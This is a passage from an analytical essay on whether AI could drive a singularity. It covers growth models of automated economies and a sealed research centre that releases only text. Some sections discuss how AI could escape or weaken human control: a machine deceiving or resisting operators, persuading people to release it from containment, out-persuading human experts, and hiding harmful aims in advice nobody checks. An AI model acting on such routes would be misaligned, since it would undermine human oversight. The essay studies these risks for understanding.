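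Chalmers had a further reply, which does not depend on proportionality. Even if algorithms are already close to their limit, machines could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, achieved in five years. Such a being would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the whole project, and Chalmers thought it would be close to AI++ even if none of its thoughts were beyond a human genius. The example exaggerates what thinking alone can do. Much of the project was building and running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and faster thinking would not have made these plants run much faster.

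### If development stops at AI+

Chess programs overtook every human player even though their ratings rose only linearly over the same decades. Diminishing returns therefore threaten the step from AI+ to AI++ more than the step from AI to AI+. Thorstad likewise grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

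Suppose the loop never starts and development stops at AI+. Chalmers suggested that this could be arranged, at least for a time, by building the first AI+ systems with a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study them before deciding whether to continue. But everyone would have to stop. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that prevents anyone from building more advanced systems until people understand the risks. Chalmers doubted that it would be ready in time, because a safe AI Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same ability. By the time it existed, somebody would probably have built an ordinary system one step more capable.

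If the stop did hold, the first two premises would be unaffected and there would still be machines more intelligent than any human, but the argument would give no reason to expect AI++. Hanson objected that rising IQ scores and cultural development would bring intelligence to that level anyway. Chalmers answered that scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in three centuries. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but not AI++.

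The case for passing the speed test becomes much weaker. AI+ only has to exceed the most intelligent person, perhaps by very little, and one slightly better scientist would not make the world's technology advance ten times as fast. Many fast copies might, but Chalmers does not assume any particular number of copies or speed in his premises. Even with unlimited copies, technical progress could become ten times as fast only if at most a tenth of the work could not be sped up. If clinical trials, construction and other slow steps made up a fifth of the work, the limit would be five times.

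Felten's argument about computing also still applies without the loop. He estimated that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human life. People value computing only for what they can do with it, he argued, and results such as better health come much more slowly than improvements in computers. AI+ might turn computing into useful results more efficiently than people have so far, but Chalmers's argument does not show that it would.

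The control test depends less on the loop. Good's worry about docility applies to a single machine, which could deceive or resist its operators without having descendants. But anyone who leaves out AI++ has to explain how that machine would gain power over its operators. Thorstad points out that slower progress gives people more time to react and rival systems more time to compete for power, so one system is less likely to dominate. Less powerful systems would have to rely on ordinary means, such as hacking, money or influence over people.

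Thorstad is addressing the claim that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he is right that this claim needs a much more detailed argument if there is no intelligence explosion. The control test is easier to meet, because people could lose control without dying out. AI+ alone could conceivably meet it, but the first two premises establish only that such machines would exist, not what goals they would have or what they could do.

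### What isolation could cut off

None of the three premises involves a network. Good did imagine, in his 1962 essay, that the first American and Russian machines might meet by satellite link and decide to merge into one. But the link was meant to avoid a conflict between them, and the explosive development of science would already have started without it. A machine on an isolated computer can still design a successor, and people or programs at the same site can build it.

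Isolation interferes with the argument only if it cuts off something the design work needs. Better software mainly requires computing power and data, and a laboratory can have both on site before it disconnects. Better chips require minerals, factories and large amounts of electricity, so most new hardware would have to come from outside, where people could refuse to deliver it. Without new deliveries, software could improve only as far as the machines on site could run it. Chalmers also noted this limit for an explosion inside a simulated world.

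## An economy run by copies of machines no smarter than people

Economic growth could accelerate sharply even if no machine became more intelligent than a person, as long as people could copy the machines cheaply. Robin Hanson's economy of copied brains is the best-known example. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, and simulate it on a computer. The emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", could do any mental work the original person could, and physical work too if it had a good enough robot body.

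In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum essay for general readers, Hanson guessed that building one emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and later copies perhaps only thousands. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, but an employer could train one emulation thoroughly and then make as many copies as it had hardware to run. The workforce would therefore grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson noted that his forecast does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence increases. The same reasoning applies to any AI that can do most human jobs, even if no one ever emulates a brain.

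### Hanson's two estimates

Hanson got his fastest estimate by comparing past eras. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. In the industrial era, world output has doubled about every 15 years. The two transitions raised the growth rate roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. After a third jump of similar size, he wrote, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by his own factors gives a slower range, about three weeks to three months. Either range easily passes the speed test, but two past transitions are very little evidence about a third.

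His growth model is more cautious. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, divided the inputs to production into human labour, computers and all other capital. At first computers are too expensive to replace people and only make them more productive. Once they are cheap enough, they take over human jobs. In either period, steady growth is

g = (a + h·n + m·p) / (1 − b − m)

Here a is the rate at which general technology improves (1% a year), n is the growth rate of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson assumed their price halves every two years, which makes p about 35%. The weights h, m and b measure how strongly output depends on human labour, computers and other capital. Before the change they are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Afterwards labour's weight shifts to computers, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27.

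| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do no human jobs | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all human jobs | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's weight | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all human jobs, but computers stop getting cheaper | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row sets p to zero to show how much of the acceleration depends on cheaper computers. Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns. His three weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Copying workers then achieves little unless each copy costs less than the one before. Somebody therefore has to keep improving computers, although the machines don't have to become smarter or design their own replacements.

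Hanson also tried a version in which technology and computers improve with use, but its results are extremely sensitive to the weights given to people and computers. Shifting a weight of 0.009 from people to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and shifting 0.01 leaves no steady growth rate, only continual acceleration. According to Nordhaus, capital's share of American income rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000, yet growth did not speed up in this way. Only part of that capital was computers, but this is still a reason to distrust this version.

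### When machines supply the labour

Standard growth theory is more generous than Hanson's model. It usually assumes constant returns, so that twice as many factories with twice as many workers make twice as much. A common equation is

Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labour. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^(1/3), which is an increase of 26%. The cost of replacing worn-out capital doubles at the same time, so an economy cannot grow for long merely by adding machines.

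If machines can do the labour, more capital also means more workers. Doubling the stock of machines then doubles both inputs, and output doubles too. Let s be the share of output that people invest and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital grows by sY − dK a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

g = s·(Y/K) − d

If the economy invests 25% of its output and 10% of its capital wears out each year, the result depends on its annual output per unit of capital.

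| Annual output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | about −2% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 3 | 65% |

Rich countries today produce output worth roughly one-third of their capital each year. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth, or any growth, because an economy would shrink if its robots were expensive enough. If people invested a quarter of output, a fully automated economy would have to produce 1.6 times the value of its capital every year to grow by 30% a year and pass the speed test. If they invested half, 0.8 times would be enough.

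Robots could plausibly reach such figures at current wages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that a robot can work about five times the hours of a full-time employee, and estimates that robots would earn enough in six months to double their number. Binder (2026) calculated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. But current wages are high because workers are scarce. In Hanson's model, wages start to fall as fast as computer prices once machines compete for the same jobs. A robot also needs steel, electricity and a factory to work in, which cost money.

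### The industrial explosion

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tried to account for the whole supply chain. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, might include electricity, ore and machining. Binder applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. He found that if robots and chips replaced human labour, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

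He assumed no new technology and no self-improving AI. The speed comes mostly from investment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They have little reason to build more factories than they can staff. Once factories can produce their own workers, almost all output can go into further growth. An economy that invested only half of its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder, and so would the stream of goods people received.

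Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots today and is short of the machine tools to build them. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also gave up coal and gas to protect the climate, output would double closer to every two years than every year. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would matter little.

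Even a doubling every two years is growth of about 41% a year, which is enough to pass the speed test. The result requires AI that can do whatever work people do at a competitive cost, and Binder admits that current systems are not close to this. It also requires robots that can do nearly everything in mines, power plants and construction, but no machine has to be more intelligent than the people it replaces.

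### Adding new ideas

Binder held technology fixed, but machine workers could also do research, and technology would then improve faster as the economy grew. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when this leads to explosive growth. In what they call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. A Type II explosion is a finite-time singularity, like the one in von Foerster's formula.

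In a fully automated economy, ordinary technical progress is enough for a Type I explosion, and human researchers could supply that progress. Better technology raises output per unit of capital, which raises the growth rate. But the acceleration can be slow. If the ratio of output to capital starts at 1 and technology improves by 2% a year, growth begins at 17% and takes about 21 years to reach 30%.

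For a Type II explosion, research must also depend on machines. Suppose the number of human workers and researchers is constant, and that

Y ∝ A^σ·K^α and dA/dt ∝ K^β·A^φ

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do and β is their share of research tasks. The exponent σ measures how much ideas add to output, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people or machines find new ones. If depreciation is left out, capital grows at a rate proportional to A^σ/K^(1−α), and ideas grow at a rate proportional to K^β/A^(1−φ). More ideas speed up the growth of capital, and more capital speeds up the growth of ideas, but each also slows its own growth as it accumulates. The effect of each on the other is the stronger one if

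σβ > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Growth is then explosive. Phil Trammell found and repaired a wrong step in the published proof. Machines don't have to do every task. If α, β and φ are all one-half, any σ above one-half is enough. If σ is 1 and ideas become much harder to find as they accumulate, with φ at −1, machines must do more than two-thirds of the tasks in both production and research. As α approaches 1, the right side shrinks towards zero, so almost any contribution from machines to research is enough.

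Aghion and colleagues conclude that a singularity is possible "without relying on an intelligence explosion per se". In their model, machines do part of the research, but they could work on crops or turbines and never on AI.

In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for the world economy, the same figure as in the speed test. Like Scott Alexander, he thought AI could revive the old loop between population and ideas. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth was plausible, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

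A newer model, from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), leaves out research. Firms accumulate data as they produce, and the data help them automate more tasks. In the paper's simplified version, output is Y = AK, where K is capital and A = Y^ω for some small positive ω. Substituting for A gives Y = K^(1/(1−ω)), so output rises more than in proportion to capital, and investing a fixed share of output makes it infinite in finite time. The result holds even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

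### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a process had begun. He tested his model's six predictions against American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015. He counted growth above 20% a year as a singularity.

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
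| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive |
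| Unmeasured gains from computers raise productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The two positive results suggest that a singularity is far off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to rise far enough.

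These tests count against a gradual build-up that had already begun by 2015. They are much weaker evidence against Hanson's transition, because in his model computers barely affect growth until they can replace people. An economist who applied the six tests a few years before the transition would get roughly Nordhaus's results. Hanson praised the tests as a good standard for future work, but noted on Overcoming Bias that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible one.

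### Tasks that resist automation

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the mechanism behind the main objection, now known as Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products become cheaper and people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk as a share of the economy in this way. Work that is hard to speed up then makes up a growing share of the economy, so overall growth slows towards the pace of that work.

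Aghion and colleagues simulated an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth settles at a constant rate and labour still receives about two-thirds of all income. Automated goods become so cheap that they account for only a third of spending. Computing may be a real example, since economic growth has not accelerated despite the enormous gains in computing that Felten described.

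The economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American history. Within individual tasks, capital's productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from people to machines that improve faster. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

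Their projections are modest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper that put output 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Growth of 13% would be extraordinary but still too slow to pass the speed test.

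Much of this disagreement is about whether machines will keep taking over tasks gradually. Hanson compared human tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea. If most jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, the water can rise for a long time with little effect and then flood nearly all of them at once. Emulations would have this sudden effect because they could match people at almost every task. The weak-links objection therefore applies better to AI that is brilliant at some tasks and useless at others than to a true copy of a worker. Aghion and colleagues note that the steady growth in their model disappears if automation is fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model in which, under a similar condition, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks.

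Binder replies that people can move into whatever tasks remain. If every product needs twenty tasks in fixed proportions, with an equal number of workers on each, and machines take over nineteen, output can't rise at all unless people change jobs. If everyone moves to the twentieth task, output can rise twentyfold before labour runs short. Spread over a decade, that is growth of about 35% a year, so an economy could pass the speed test even if machines could never do the last task. But if machines could do only half the tasks, output could at most double. The argument also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining work, which is doubtful for work such as surgery.

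Binder's other reply is that singing and babysitting may become relatively expensive without slowing the production of steel or robots. This is true, but Jones and Tonetti measure the value of all output, including services, while Binder counts physical production and does not try to convert it into GDP. Both could be right about the same economy. It might have a thousand times as many machines but only modest growth in GDP, because machines had become almost worthless compared with an hour of human care.

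Physical work would be a more serious obstacle, because Binder's economy can't copy itself without it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the possibility that some essential physical tasks remain hard to automate. If computing power stops growing, people keep these jobs as long as automating them would take too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if no amount of it could automate some essential task. A task that is hard to automate could therefore delay an industrial explosion for a long time, but only a task that is impossible to automate could prevent one forever, and remote-controlled machines already do many kinds of skilled physical work.

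*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is human checking. Machines can produce more than people can verify, and unverified work may look valuable while it damages the economy. This limit matters less for basic industry, where factories can weigh steel and test engines, than for advice or management. Still, any large organisation needs to know whether its plans and accounts are sound. If people insist on checking these personally, their reading speed will roughly limit how fast the economy can grow.

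### Losing control to ordinary machines

People could lose control of this economy without any machine outwitting them. Hanson expected that human labour would no longer earn most income, although owners of land and businesses would become very rich. Human wages could still rise if wealthy people wanted human servants and entertainers. Everyone else would depend on property, charity or the state. Fast machine minds would also take over important positions in organisations and sideline slow human committees and regulators. If output doubles every year, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to an economy eight times as large as when it was proposed.

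Binder is more worried about what happens to governments. States have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and this has given citizens some power over their rulers. A government that taxes robots and fights with drones doesn't need its citizens for either. He compares it to an oil state whose rulers can ignore the population. Researchers call the general process gradual disempowerment. People lose influence because institutions stop depending on them, even if nobody seizes power.

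The comparison with oil is evidence of a risk, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People would also begin the transition in charge of every parliament, court and army, so they could in theory tax the machines, distribute ownership and keep human officials in the most important positions. Binder himself thinks none of the bad outcomes are inevitable. Whether the economy passes the control test therefore depends on what people do in the early years, while the state still needs them. If they do little, it could plausibly pass that test too, some time after it passes the speed test.

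International competition limits what governments can do, because each has a reason to move quickly and worry about institutions later. When output doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier has four times its rival's industrial production. Weak links would not necessarily help. Jones warns that they may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm. A system that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack banks or a virology laboratory long before machines could run the economy.

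### What isolation would block

Isolation would prevent this kind of growth, because it comes entirely from putting machines to work. A million emulations in a sealed building can't mine ore, staff a factory or earn money to buy more hardware. If nobody supplied them with new computers or used their work, the cycle in which output pays for more machines and those machines produce more output would never start.

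But an air gap does not stop goods and services, which the boundary would have to do. A factory robot can run on a local network without an internet connection. Binder's automated sector needs no human labour and no supplies from the rest of the economy, so in principle it could expand behind a perfect air gap, without hacking or self-modification, as long as it had enough land, minerals and energy there. To prevent this, governments would have to limit how many robots people could build and what jobs machines could do, which is closer to labour or trade law than to computer security.

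Such limits would also prevent the gains from automation. According to Binder, full automation could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so. If a rival's output doubled every year, a country that kept its machines idle for five years would fall behind by a factor of 32. Binder therefore doubts that any ban would last, since it would have to cover every country and the temptation to break it would never go away. Hanson expected a huge black market in cheap robots unless enforcement was harsh and worldwide. Both arguments apply to a world where the machines already exist and are profitable. A ban would be easier to enforce while only a few factories could make advanced chips.

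Some machine workers would need no robots or factories. Hanson expected emulations in research, law and administration to spend their whole lives in virtual environments. A ban on physical labour would not affect these workers, and they could work inside a sealed building as long as someone outside was allowed to read what they wrote.

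## A sealed research centre from which only text leaves

Suppose a building houses AI systems more able than any human scientist. Engineers have frozen the systems' weights, so the models never improve, and the building has no network connection. People bring in questions and data, carry out written answers and act on those they choose. This arrangement keeps only one driver of the usual singularity scenario, the systems' great intelligence.

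### Why a perfect seal is useless

Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, which he called the leakproof singularity. Engineers would create AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, and watch it from outside. Several generations of increasingly intelligent machines might develop there before anyone decided whether to release them. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009) reports a conference talk in which Chalmers called simulated worlds the most plausible and the safest route to far superhuman machines.

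In his 2010 paper, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is impossible, or at least pointless. A machine that has no effect on people is no use to them, and as soon as they look into the machine's simulated world, information leaves it. He therefore put more weight on keeping information about people from getting in, because a vastly more intelligent machine could use that information to work out what would persuade them to release it. He thought such a machine would almost certainly get out if it wanted to, but isolation might work for a while with earlier, weaker ones.

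A research centre can't follow the rule about inputs. Its machines need the scientific literature to answer users' questions about real cells and materials, and today's language models learn from human writing. Martin Budden, a reader of Wood's post, raised a related problem: a mind that developed without contact with people might be too alien to talk to. Any useful containment therefore has to let information through in both directions, and its designers can choose only how much passes and who reads it.

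Text that people read can carry only a little data out of the centre. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters would fill hundreds of millions of printed pages, so nobody could hide them in a report. But the text could include a computer program or the design of a better AI. If people outside used the centre's advice to train its successor, they would restart Good's loop themselves. The case therefore tests something new only if nobody uses the advice that way.

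### Geniuses without a network

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a suitable workforce in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies can use the internet, order materials and operate laboratory robots, so his version is not sealed. But he adds that they could tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students, and this requires only text.

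Amodei guesses that such a workforce would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that major discoveries, often new ways to measure or alter living things, come perhaps once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress, and that a shortage of talent limits how often they come. The same few researchers tend to make them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

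He also lists what intelligence can't speed up, at least at first. Cells and animals grow only so fast. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits are slow to change, and physics sets limits. Because many experiments have to be done in sequence, Amodei is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of this but expects slower progress, because it considers human failings, institutions and laws tighter constraints than Amodei does.

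Amodei mentions self-improvement only in a footnote, where he says AI will probably help to create better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other things will by then be holding science back. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant objected that AI progress had no reason to stop at the level of the best humans. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but setting later AI progress aside makes the estimate more useful for a centre with frozen weights, because Amodei's tenfold gain comes almost entirely from how good, fast and numerous the copies are on the first day.

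### How many copies make a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worked out a similar figure for technology as a whole. They estimate that total research effort, human and artificial, would have to grow at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. A tenfold increase would fall far short because discoveries get harder, as in Thorstad's fishing pond, and because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, going ten times as fast would take a hundred times as many researchers, even before ideas became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

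Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers together. It has no feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and training runs have stopped growing.

| What grows over the decade | Increase | Does it need new models? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that run the AI | 1,000-fold | No |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 10,000-fold | Mostly yes |
| Both together | 10-million-fold | Mostly yes |

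The combined growth is a thousand times more than is needed. But freezing the weights is a stricter condition than having no feedback loop, because it also rules out the better models that human engineers would build. That leaves little more than the growth in the table's first row. On the simple estimate, a thousandfold increase in copies is roughly enough for a century of progress in a decade, but it is ten times too small once experiments and equipment are included. It would also require a steady supply of new computers.

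If no new hardware arrives, the centre has only the copies it starts with. A million copies at Amodei's speeds would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at about ten million, so the centre would supply between one and ten times the world's present research labour, far less than 600 times. The copies might close the gap by being better researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If the copies' thinking were also a hundred times as productive as an ordinary researcher's, the centre would supply 100 to 1,000 times the present effort. This is probably too generous, because part of a brilliant scientist's advantage comes from reaching the best problems first, which a million copies can't all do.

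### The share of research that is thinking

Slow steps limit research in the same way as they limited Thorstad's algorithm. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the general formula. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI does it s times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the thinking now takes p/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times as fast | Thought 100 times as fast | Thought takes no time |
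|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making thought 100 times as fast speeds up research tenfold only if thinking makes up about 91% of the time research takes now. At the lower end of Amodei's range, where the copies think ten times as fast as people, thinking would have to make up all of that time.

Good measurements of this share are hard to find, but Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett offer some indirect evidence in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that six of them need abstract reasoning alone. If all the tasks took equal time, thinking would make up 43% of the job, and doing it instantly would make the whole job only 1.75 times as fast.

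That figure is probably too low for the sealed centre. Erdil and Barnett exclude the task of planning and directing studies, for instance, although an adviser who can only write could do much of the planning. If the centre could do everything except the three most obviously manual tasks (handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment), the limit would be 4.7 times. Tasks differ in length, so neither number measures real working time, but both are well below ten.

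Amodei could reply that a scientist's working day is the wrong thing to measure. On his account, most of CRISPR's 25 years passed before anyone had the necessary idea, and a survey of laboratory tasks would not count that time as thinking. For discoveries like this, thinking could well take up more than 90% of the time. For a drug that already exists, the share may be close to zero, because doctors still have to treat patients and see what happens to them.

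Better thinking can also shorten the experimental work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Amodei points out that many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes huge numbers of patients. When a treatment works very well, approval is quicker, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. If experiments take half of a project's time and thinking becomes 100 times as fast, finishing the project ten times as fast requires cutting the experimental time to less than a fifth of what it was. That seems possible in fields where many experiments can run side by side, but someone outside the centre would have to provide the laboratories and technicians.

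The gains would therefore be very uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. They argue that overall progress is an average, so a century of progress in a decade is possible even if medicine and particle physics stand still. The arithmetic is right, but the average depends on how much weight each field gets, and a world with a century of new mathematics but no new medicine would not be much like the one we would otherwise have in 2125.

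Sealing the centre adds another bottleneck, because people have to read the answers. According to Amodei, an AI system can write a page in about 20 seconds. At that rate, a million copies would write 50,000 pages a second. Someone who reads a page every two minutes for eight hours a day reads 240 pages, so one second of output would take them more than 200 working days. The centre would have to summarise its own work, and people would see only a tiny part of the reasoning behind each answer.

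### What research alone adds to growth

Erdil and Barnett argue more broadly that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development produced only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge. The American economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour.

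If they are right, a centre that releases only text gives up most of what its machines could do for the economy. If its advice multiplied the contribution of research by ten and changed nothing else, American productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to 5.5% a year. That would be remarkable, but far below the 30% growth in world output that the speed test requires. The centre could still pass the test on technical progress, at least in fields where progress depends almost entirely on thought.

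Critics of the essay objected that people would value a cure for cancer far more than its effect on output suggests. That is surely true, but the objection is about welfare, and Erdil and Barnett were writing about growth. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one of the two agreed that AI will eventually match or surpass people in virtually every domain, but did not think this showed that automated research would matter more than broad automation.

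A stronger reply is that the historical figures come from a period when research effort grew slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it now grows by less than 5% a year, so past data are weak evidence about the effects of a 600-fold increase. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that fully automated research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. The centre's reports could also contain designs for better robots. Companies that built these robots could start the economy of machine workers that the seal was supposed to prevent, though the same weak links would slow it down.

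### Persuasion through text

People decide what to do with every answer, so they formally stay in control. They could still lose control in practice if the text persuaded them to do things they would otherwise reject.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The persuasive AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

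| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect higher than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

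The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

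When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring if a reader immediately does something irreversible.

It is unclear how far these results apply to a research centre. The participants were volunteers discussing politics with a stranger, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The centre's readers would know that a machine had written the text, and they could take a week over it and consult colleagues. Knowing the source may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The experiment with slower, shorter replies suggests that supervisors could reduce the danger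 by limiting how many words leave the centre and how quickly. They would lose little research, because people can read only a fraction of the output anyway. But some danger would remain, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

### Advice that nobody can check

Even if the centre never tried to persuade anyone, it could weaken human control by being right so often that people stopped checking its work. Suppose 99% of its recommendations are sound and people follow a hundred of them without checking. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are sound is 37%. If reviewers check one report in twenty at random, a single harmful report has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Other copies of the model could review every report, but they would probably make the same mistakes and would share any hidden aim.

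A chemist can test a suggested catalyst in an afternoon, but advice about a treaty or a pension system may take decades to prove good or bad. Even then, nobody will know what would have happened otherwise.

Faster progress would leave less time for such judgements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years compressed into ten. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also describe a version in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government in that position would be tempted to ask the centre what to do, and would risk falling behind its rivals if it did not.

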